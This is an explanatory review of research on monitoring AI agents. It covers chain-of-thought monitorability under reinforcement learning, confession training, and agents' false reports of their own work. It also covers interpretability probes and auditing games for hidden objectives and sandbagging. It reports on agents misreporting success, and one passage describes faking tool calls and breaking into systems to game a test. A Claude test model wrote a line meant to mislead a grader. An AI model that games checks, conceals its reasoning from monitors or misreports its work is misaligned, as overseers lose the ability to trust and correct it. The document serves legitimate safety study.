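The first result was that the monitor became much less accurate on the mathematics and Lean tasks, even when training rewarded only the task and did not penalise the trace. The models wrote plausible working, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the loophole. In Google's comparison run, by contrast, mentions held steady without pressure on the reasoning. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that earlier work was also inconsistent on whether reinforcement learning harms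 monitorability. A developer who has never penalised traces therefore cannot assume that they are still informative.

Adding a penalty from the monitor made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. Anwar and colleagues also had a model grade the finished traces for coverage (how complete the written reasoning is) on Emmons and colleagues' 0-to-4 scale.

| Reward during training | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
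|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor penalty | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor penalty and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

On coding and mathematics tasks, the monitor penalty raised coverage but made the traces more misleading. All the traces were almost perfectly legible. High legibility and coverage scores are therefore weak evidence of honesty in a model trained against a monitor.

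With the mutual-information reward, the model stopped cheating on the coding task and never started cheating on the mathematics task, even though the monitor penalty was still in place. On Lean, it cheated less but did not stop.

A model could try to earn this reward by copying its answer into the trace. To test that, Anwar and colleagues trained the larger GPT-OSS-120B on science questions and, in two of three conditions, told it what the reward favoured. The share of traces that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 26% in one of those two conditions and 55% in the other, but a judge found deliberate exploitation in only about 1%. The effect on accuracy is unclear. The model scored 91% with the task reward alone and 82% with this reward and the ordinary prompt, but 90% and 91% in the two conditions that described the reward.

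The reward also has a theoretical limit. Anwar and colleagues prove that a trace must carry information about the output to help a monitor, but that this information is not sufficient. If the travel agent's trace ends with "so I will take the 14:10 flight", it predicts the booking perfectly but gives no information about the commission. The paper's analysis covers properties that someone could judge from the output, such as whether code cheats. Anwar and colleagues are unsure whether it extends to properties of the process that produced the output, which include the agent's reasons.

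### Rewarding agreement between the trace and the outcome

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, train models on pairs of prompts, one of which contains an added *intervention*. The intervention can be a relevant fact, a suggested answer, pressure to underperform or an incentive to deceive. Each has a target outcome, such as the deceptive answer. Their reinforcement-learning version uses two separate judgements: whether the answer reaches the target, and whether the reasoning trace commits to the target and cites the intervention as a reason.

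| | Trace cites the intervention and commits to the target | Trace does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reaches the target | +4 | −2 |
| Answer does not reach the target | −2 | 0 |

The other two versions use a copy of the original model as a teacher and give it extra guidance that encourages it to describe the intervention's role. One trains the model to imitate the teacher's responses, and the other uses the teacher's predictions to correct the model's own traces token by token.

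They trained two Qwen3.5 models (4 and 9 billion parameters) and Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion), and tested each with three monitors on 12 tasks from another group's benchmark. Their main measure multiplies the monitorability score by the share of off-target answers that the monitor did not flag. It rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, by between 0.01 and 30.5 points out of 100.

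The monitorability score is an upper bound, so a higher score does not guarantee better detection. Suppose an attribute caused 100 of 500 correct diagnoses and the monitor flags 50 of the 500 traces. The detection rate is 50% if all 50 flagged traces are among those 100, and 0% if none are. Fu and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the lowest rate consistent with the data, and the result still improved in 26 of the 27 combinations. On individual tasks, the two versions of the score sometimes moved in opposite directions, and results on some tasks became considerably worse.

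In one example of the improvement, a product manager is launching a VPN app that secretly collects user data, and the intervention warns that downloads and a promotion are at stake. The original Qwen3.5-9B writes that it refuses to deceive anyone, then recommends advertising the app's privacy. The trained versions make the same recommendation, but their traces connect it to the pressure for downloads or promotion. All three monitors flagged the trained versions' traces in every judgement, while the original's trace was flagged in only one of 12.

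The reward table gives a model 4 points for deceiving and admitting it in the trace, but nothing for ignoring the incentive and answering honestly. A developer who used the table would need to check separately whether the model had begun to deceive more often, since the scores measure how well a monitor detects deception, not how common it is.

### Influences that the training did not cover

Nobody can list in advance everything that might sway an agent, so these methods are useful mainly if their gains extend to influences that weren't covered in training. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

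Hase and Potts kept six cues out of training. Qwen3-235B's combined score on them, which balances detection against false alarms, still rose from 35% to 70%. The improvement also carried over to other sets of questions. But for cues against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. The difference is surprising because the two kinds of cue changed the model's answers about equally often.

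Models were also trained separately to write traces that predict answers to related questions, such as one that asks for the least of something instead of the most. The gain was about 2 points, and training on either kind of question did not help with the other.

This suggests that training on "an expert prefers this answer" might lead the travel agent to mention a commission that favours one airline, but not an instruction to avoid another, even though both could produce the same booking.

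Fu and colleagues covered a wider range of interventions, but tested the models on the same broad kinds of intervention used in training. They did not test models instructed to conceal their reasons or evade a monitor. The mutual-information reward does not require developers to specify which influences a model should disclose, but it worked less well on Lean. All three methods change the reasoning trace itself, unlike training a model to admit faults after it finishes.

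### How far models can shape their traces on request

A model could also write a misleading trace without being trained to, if it knew that someone was reading the trace and it could control what it wrote. Researchers test this control by asking models to follow instructions about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. *Controllability* is the share of traces that follow the instructions.

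OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning. They scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on more than 13,000 tasks. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control. Longer reasoning reduced control, as did reinforcement learning, which cut one small model's score by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly.

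Some models score higher. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, measured 50% for GLM-5.2 on a different selection of instructions, against 8% for Qwen3-32B and 3% for OLMo-3.1-32B. They also found that low scores partly reflect the fixed way some models begin their reasoning, and that compliance can rise a good deal without further training. A low score is therefore not a reliable upper limit on what a model can do.

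High controllability need not make a model harder to monitor, either. Van Deventer and colleagues compared 12 models and found that those better at adding text or changing its style were mostly more monitorable. Those better at leaving information out were sometimes less monitorable, which would concern a safety team. The two abilities tended not to occur together (the average correlation across models was −0.29), so a single average over all the instructions can hide how well a model leaves information out. With only 12 models, these correlations are suggestive at best, and none of the instructions asked a model to mislead anyone.

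OpenAI points out that training pressure can still change a reasoning trace when controllability is low. In the invented example, training favoured the attempts that left the sentence out, so the travel agent never had to decide to conceal anything.

### Who knows how a model was trained

Suppose two agents each take a shortcut in 100 of 1,000 tasks. The first fails to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts and the second 36.4%, the rates from the start and end of Google's run. Of the traces that mention no shortcut, 1.2% of the first agent's and 3.9% of the second's conceal one. Such a trace is therefore about three times as likely to conceal a shortcut if it comes from the second agent, even if both agents wrote the same words.

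A customer can't rely entirely on a developer's policy to know which kind of agent they have. OpenAI has committed not to put direct training pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models, but graders in some of its runs had access to the reasoning by mistake, including for 1.5% of the attempts used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes a similar error that exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It was at least the second such incident at Anthropic. Outsiders know about these errors because the companies disclosed them.

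It is hard to establish how much harm the errors did. One commenter on the Anthropic post argued that they did none, because the affected tasks, such as office work and operating a computer through its screen, should have been graded only on their results. Another replied that a grader may well mark down a trace that announces an intention to cheat. A third cited Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.7, with 7.8% of episodes affected, and Opus 4.8, with far fewer. The difference in exposure had no significant effect on some of the company's monitorability tests, though the two models presumably differ in other ways.

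After accidentally grading its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, OpenAI investigated the effects and shared a draft with Redwood Research, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence that serious damage was unlikely. Access to the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The reviewer mostly agreed, but described a case that this evidence would miss. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one attempt in a thousand, and the grader marked down only those attempts, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. The rest of its reasoning would not change, so the monitorability score would stay the same. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed mentions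 of that kind at perhaps 3%.

To narrow this down, an outsider would need to know the total amount of training, because even a tiny fraction of a very large run could be enough. OpenAI treats that figure as commercially sensitive. Earlier models matter too, because developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of old ones, which could pass on habits of concealment.

The reviewer found OpenAI's case very reasonable for a reader who trusts the company to have resolved the open questions well, but "absolutely not convincing" for one who suspects it of disclosing facts selectively. OpenAI had added several important facts at the reviewer's request. A customer who buys a flight agent usually can't request such facts, and so has only the developer's word that the model's reasoning has had no such training.

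## Agents' reports on what they have done

An agent's report on finished work is easier to check than its reasoning, because the work usually leaves a record that the agent did not write. If the travel agent reports that it has booked a seat, the airline's system will show whether it has. Researchers have compared many such reports with the records and found that false claims of success are common, especially when the work is long or a tool fails.

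### The email that was still there

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave several agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to a chat server (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail. One agent, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, gave Ash a fictional password to keep secret and later asked Ash to delete the email containing the password.

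Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When Natalie kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option, and asked her to confirm. It then reported "Email account RESET completed" and claimed that the secret was gone. But it had deleted only the email setup on its own machine, which cut off its own access to its mail. The messages were still on the servers of the email provider, Proton, and Chris could still see the one with the password on Proton's website.

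The researchers knew that Ash's claim was false because Chris looked at the mailbox itself, which another company held and the reset did not touch. A log of Ash's commands would not have been enough to expose it, because the reset did run. The next day, Chris asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it, and Ash spread the false account in a post about how "Nuclear options work".

In another case, a researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and then monitor that file. Ash started two background scripts and announced "Setup Complete!" This was true, but Ash didn't mention that both scripts were endless loops that would run until somebody stopped them. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly said this would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left both scripts running. The model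 could therefore give the missing warning when asked.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures occur, and did not try to estimate how often.

### Long tasks that an agent could finish

Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents overclaim in ordinary file reviews. They gave 12 models five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a set of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into each model's context window, all the tools worked, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

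A program then searched the transcript for lines that occur in only one of the files. A file counted as read if the agent had been shown at least one such line. Even by this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A language model sorted these incomplete runs into three groups by comparing the agent's report with the list of files the agent had read.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
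|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, mainly because its reports tended not to mention coverage at all.

Someone who receives a report claiming a complete review needs to know how often such claims are false. The agents made 409 false claims. Even if all 366 complete runs also claimed to be complete, 409 of 775 claims, or 53%, would be false, so on these tasks the claim was weak evidence that a review was complete.

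Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that had read something from every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed more, 77%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. Requiring agents to hand parts of the work to subagents improved coverage, but when reviews were still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap.

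Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mostly by testing Claude Opus. These rates therefore do not represent agents' work in general.

### Tasks that cannot be done

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents 200 tasks that were impossible to complete. They disabled the tool for reading a file, supplied an irrelevant file, or asked for a download that could not work. An agent that guessed or simulated an answer still counted as honest if it disclosed that it had done so.

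When the reading tool was broken, the share of answers that omitted the failure ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. In another set of tasks, the folder also contained a readable file with a similar name. In 90% of cases, GLM-4.5 answered from that file without mentioning the switch. Some agents wrote a file themselves and passed it off as the one they had failed to download. This is harder to catch than a false sentence, because a user who checked the folder would have found a file there.

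Developers have known about the problem since at least April 2025, when the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed actions it had never taken. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. The training may have helped with impossible tasks but not with long ones, but nobody has published a comparison of the same model with and without it.

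### Reports to working developers

Experiments can make a problem look more common than it is, so records of ordinary work are a useful check. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%). Unfaithful claims included those that went beyond the evidence, so some may have happened to be true.

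Among 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% overstated the agent's success, often after the agent had done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check of the previous version. A customer who asked either agent for evidence would have received real test results that did not support the claim.

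*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including those in SWE-chat, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. Of these episodes, 22.6% involved an agent's inaccurate report on its own work. This is a share of complaints, not of sessions, and it excludes false reports that developers did not notice. The share grew over time, but the overall rate of complaints fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent.

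A model's honesty about failure can also change when its developer retrains it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times with the same procedure on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The researchers then kept the random seed and the data the same and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters tiny rounding errors. Admission rates still ranged from 19% to 85%. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a reward that does not specify whether the model should admit failure. Admission rates also varied widely in two larger models, though their ability to solve the puzzles varied more than the small model's. A developer's measurement of one version's honesty is therefore weak evidence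 about the next version's, even if both perform equally well.

### Rewarding a second, honest report

One response is to reward admissions directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second report, called a *confession*, when a system message after its answer asks for one. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

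During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission.

The judge can be wrong about confessions too, so the model might learn to lie to it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is usually easier than lying. If an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, training favours the trick. If denying the trick would fool the confession judge half the time, admitting it earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time. This is likely, because the model can point to the exact line of code.

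In an OpenAI experiment, a model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and a weak judge that was bad at counting words scored the results. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a percentage of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed also depends on how often the model broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke them in half of all cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

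According to OpenAI, almost all the misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. If the travel agent misreads "seat held" as "booked", its confession will probably repeat the error, even if training has made it honest. Results also got worse on one test that gave the model a reason to underperform, since a high score would prevent its deployment. In most of the misses on that test, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not admit why.

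A critic on LessWrong, in *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, accepts that the argument probably holds today but doubts that it will for long. An admission is easy to verify because it identifies a specific problem to check, whereas verifying a confession that everything is fine is as hard as checking the original work. A more capable model might also get better at predicting which false confessions the judge would accept.

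Admissions can be wrong too. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B was asked about four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, and it admitted to each on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been accurate, since ordinary models sometimes invent citations. Even so, it is best to check a confession against the records before relying on it.

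Some evidence suggests that training models to admit mistakes also makes them more honest about more serious matters. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. When questioned, these models revealed nearly all the hidden objectives that researchers had written into their instructions, while untrained models revealed almost none. Because the objectives were in the models' instructions, this does not show that a model can report an aim it acquired in training.

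### Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider does

A confession is most valuable if the model has information about itself that nobody else could get from the records. Researchers test for this *privileged access* by comparing one model's statements about itself with a second model's statements about the first.

In the best-known positive result, Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, such as the second character of its reply to a given prompt. A second model trained on the same facts about the first model predicted the first model's behaviour less accurately.

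Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that the second model in Binder's experiment may have been too different from the first. They compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in their random starting values. They measured which sentence in a pair each model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than one would expect from its similarity to the other models. This weakens the interpretation of Binder's result but does not refute it, because these models were not trained to predict their own behaviour.

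Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that a model's explanation of one decision helps predict its decision in a similar case. A model judged a case, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer to a slightly different case. Across 18 models, reading the explanation removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger.

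But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 was asked about a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

Models do worse at describing their general tendencies. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their past behaviour and then predicted how they would behave on a set of tests. Their predictions correlated with the results at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records reached 0.28. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) asked models which considerations would decide their forecasts, and they were at most marginally more accurate about their own forecasts than about another model's. These findings may be compatible with those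 of Mayne and colleagues, since a model explaining a decision it has just made can draw on the computation behind that decision, but this computation doesn't help it describe its general habits.

Jack Lindsey tested a more direct kind of self-knowledge in Claude models by adding a pattern that represents a concept, such as writing in capitals, to a model's internal activity. The models could sometimes detect the change. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspected that the models were detecting only that something was unusual. Drawing on research into human self-report, including Nisbett and Wilson's, they added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards the concept. Four open models often reported tampering in this condition too. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude model that Lindsey used. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness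 in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but that this does not show awareness of their own processing. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

Customers need to know whether an agent can tell if its work is good. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own run and forecast its score on hidden tests. Every model's forecasts were too high on average, by 13 to 40 points.

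### What an independent log can settle

The harness, rather than the model, normally logs an agent's actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with such logs in 5,115 SWE-chat sessions. A typical session contained 59 actions and a typical report only four claims. On average, a report referred to 9% of the actions. Some brevity is unavoidable, but someone who reads only the report learns nothing about most of what the agent did.

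Checking the log of an agent's actions can disprove some claims. One agent reported "All tests pass" after running only text searches over the test files. Another reported pushing its changes when the log contained no push command. A claim such as "the bug is fixed" is harder to check, because the log shows only whether the agent ran a test that could support it.

Logs are long, so people increasingly use models to compare them with reports, and the choice of model matters. The model used by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich marked 67% of 99 claims as supported by the log, while a human reader accepted only 36%. Yang and colleagues had more success when they gave GPT-6 Astra a list of typical faults to look for. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims they had identified, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they instead asked the same model a single open question, it found only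 60%.

A log can also be incomplete. Some harnesses store subagents' actions separately, so Smyth and colleagues had to collect those records before they could count the files read. A log of Ash's tool calls would show that Ash started the two endless scripts, but not necessarily what the scripts did afterwards. It would also cover only Ash's machine, and the email was on Proton's servers.

A log is also not independent if the agent can change it. Ash and the other agents kept daily notes on their activity in files they could edit. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an evaluation organisation, into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to game a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The recording program therefore has to be one the agent cannot access or change, and signed receipts like those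 Gupta proposes make later changes detectable.

Even a complete and genuine log does not show why an agent reported what it did. The log of the agent that reported "All tests pass" would contain the same text searches and no test whether the agent had misread its search results, produced the sentence because graders had rewarded such sentences in training, or repeated its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the actions.

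Experiments can narrow down the motive for a false report by changing the agent's incentives. *DecepEval* (2026) compared agents under neutral instructions with agents under pressure to report success, and the pressured agents misreported more often in all three kinds of task. One agent, told that honestly reporting unmodified code would bring an immediate penalty, correctly identified the defect but overstated how much of the work it had completed. The comparison is good evidence that pressure increases false reports, though not that it caused any particular one.

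## Reading intentions from a model's internal states

The airline's records can show what the travel agent booked, but no outside record shows what it was aiming to do. So far, every check has inferred the aim from what the agent wrote or did, and agents with different aims can behave identically for a long time. Someone with access to the model can also examine the numbers it computes. Researchers can read some facts from those numbers, such as which answer a model is about to give, but it is much less clear whether they can read its aim.

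### Activations and probes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an *activation*, and passes it to the next layer. A small model such as Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each list, so a 1,000-token reasoning trace produces about 92 million numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a company announcement, compares activations to brain activity, which is also hard to decode.

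A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(property) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

where h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose the travel company wants a probe for favouritism towards its partner airline. It could run the agent 1,000 times, label each run by whether the agent booked the partner, and adjust w and b until the probe's outputs match the labels on 800 of the runs. The other 200 would show whether the probe works on runs it was not fitted to.

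### Answers that come before the deliberation

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to find out when a model settles on an answer. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on multiple-choice questions. At many points in each reasoning trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the activations up to that point. Simple probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so this one learned which tokens to give more weight.
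- The researchers cut the trace off and made the model answer immediately.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace and reported whether it had indicated an answer yet.

On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the first two methods were already accurate at the start of the trace, while the text reader caught up only later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between how fast the probe and the text reader improved, with zero meaning the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the text reader lagged somewhat behind the probe even on hard questions.

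In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe predicted the final answer with at least 90% confidence throughout. In one of these traces, the question was what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. The 215 traces contained fewer than half as many changes of mind per step as the others, which suggests that when a model writes that it is reconsidering, it is usually uncertain.

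Boppana and colleagues call the confident traces "performative", which suggests pretence, but a model that was checking an answer it had already reached internally would produce the same readings. Such checking can change the answer. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in one answer before the model identified, at step 38, that the question concerned a newer version of the language and switched answers. A confident probe reading therefore shows the model's current leading answer, which may still change.

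A second experiment tested whether the written steps affect the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step of its trace, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. This table gives the share of continuations that followed the error to a wrong answer.

| Model | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Academic subjects (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
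|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama mostly did not follow errors in easy arithmetic but often did on hard tasks. The DeepSeek model, which learned from a model trained to reason at length, followed errors much less often. The measured rates for hard reasoning are probably too high, because some correct answers were scored as wrong. When human reviewers checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations, they found that it followed the error in 24% of cases for hard reasoning, 15% for academic subjects and none for arithmetic, so difficulty still had an effect, but a smaller one.

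Both studies add to earlier evidence that a trace affects the answer more when the task is hard for the model. However, as in the hint experiments, a step that influences the answer may leave out what prompted it.

### A detector for unfaithful traces

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) try to detect unfaithful traces from activations. Their method, VERITAS, uses a technique that translates an activation into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They took pairs of faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question and found the words that best separated them at each layer and in each fifth of the trace. Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were associated with faithful traces. A simple classifier then scores a new trace by how strongly its activations match the separating words, where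 the matches occur and how they change.

The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful traces, over five datasets. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the trace | 0.575 | 0.502 |
| Following the answer's probability through the trace | 0.655 | 0.611 |
| Ordinary probe on the last token | 0.637 | 0.644 |
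| VERITAS | 0.749 | 0.737 |

The paper's headline gain of 16% over probing is relative, equal to about 10 percentage points. The language model that read the traces had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a stronger model might narrow the gap. When Wang and colleagues applied a detector to a dataset it had not been trained on, it kept 88% to 90% of its score. Guessing would score 0.5, so a fall from about 0.72 to 0.64 removes roughly a third of the detector's advantage over guessing.

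The source of the activations is a bigger problem for studying intentions. Other models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote most of the traces. Wang and colleagues fed these traces to Qwen and Llama and recorded the activations of the model reading them. VERITAS therefore detects patterns that go with unfaithful text. It can work on text from closed models, but the reading model's activations cannot show what the writing model intended.

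### Descriptions of activations in English

A probe can only look for a property that someone thought of in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method without this restriction. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short English description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

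In one case, a test version of Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without using a macro. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. Its written output did not mention a grader, but according to descriptions of its activations, the line was meant to mislead one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a separate test in which Qwen3-8B did office tasks with a broken tool. When the model invented a record without disclosing it, descriptions of its activations sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". Such a phrase is some evidence that the model registered the record as fake, which its log would not show. Results in this test varied a great deal between trained autoencoders.

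The descriptions also contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often invent details of the text the model was reading, though they usually get its general theme right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise readers to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, attribute the problem to the training reward, which is high when a description distinguishes one activation from others, even if it misdescribes the activation's role. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this with an experiment. The true description of an activation scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it outscored fluent versions of itself with one or more false claims only 56% to 64% of the time,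 when chance would give 50%.

### Looking for a planted objective

To test whether investigators can uncover a hidden aim, researchers need a model whose aim they already know. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden aim and another team looks for it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a well-known game of this kind in 2025. Their model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the model's objective. Success depended heavily on samples of the training data, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), and the team without them failed. That makes the result less encouraging, because an aim that a model acquired by accident might not correspond to any particular documents.

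Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and an AI investigator. The model had read an invented research paper listing 52 biases of scoring systems, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and had learned to act on 47 of them. Anthropic reports that the investigator, without access to the training data, identified the motive behind these biases in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% with other tools. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the motive.

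*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, led by the UK AI Security Institute, that made the task harder by including harmless models. Investigators received five models. Two had learned to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the investigators. In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could question the models and read their activations. They classified one model correctly. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also retrain the models. They classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model harmless.

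The probes in that game correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, but they also flagged harmless ones. Retraining was the most useful method. Retraining on a single worked example restored both underperforming models to their full ability, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing the problem than at detecting it.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the games to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's interests or flattery of Anthropic's researchers. They also trained every model to avoid confessing. An AI investigator could chat with each model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right.

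| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies many different openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

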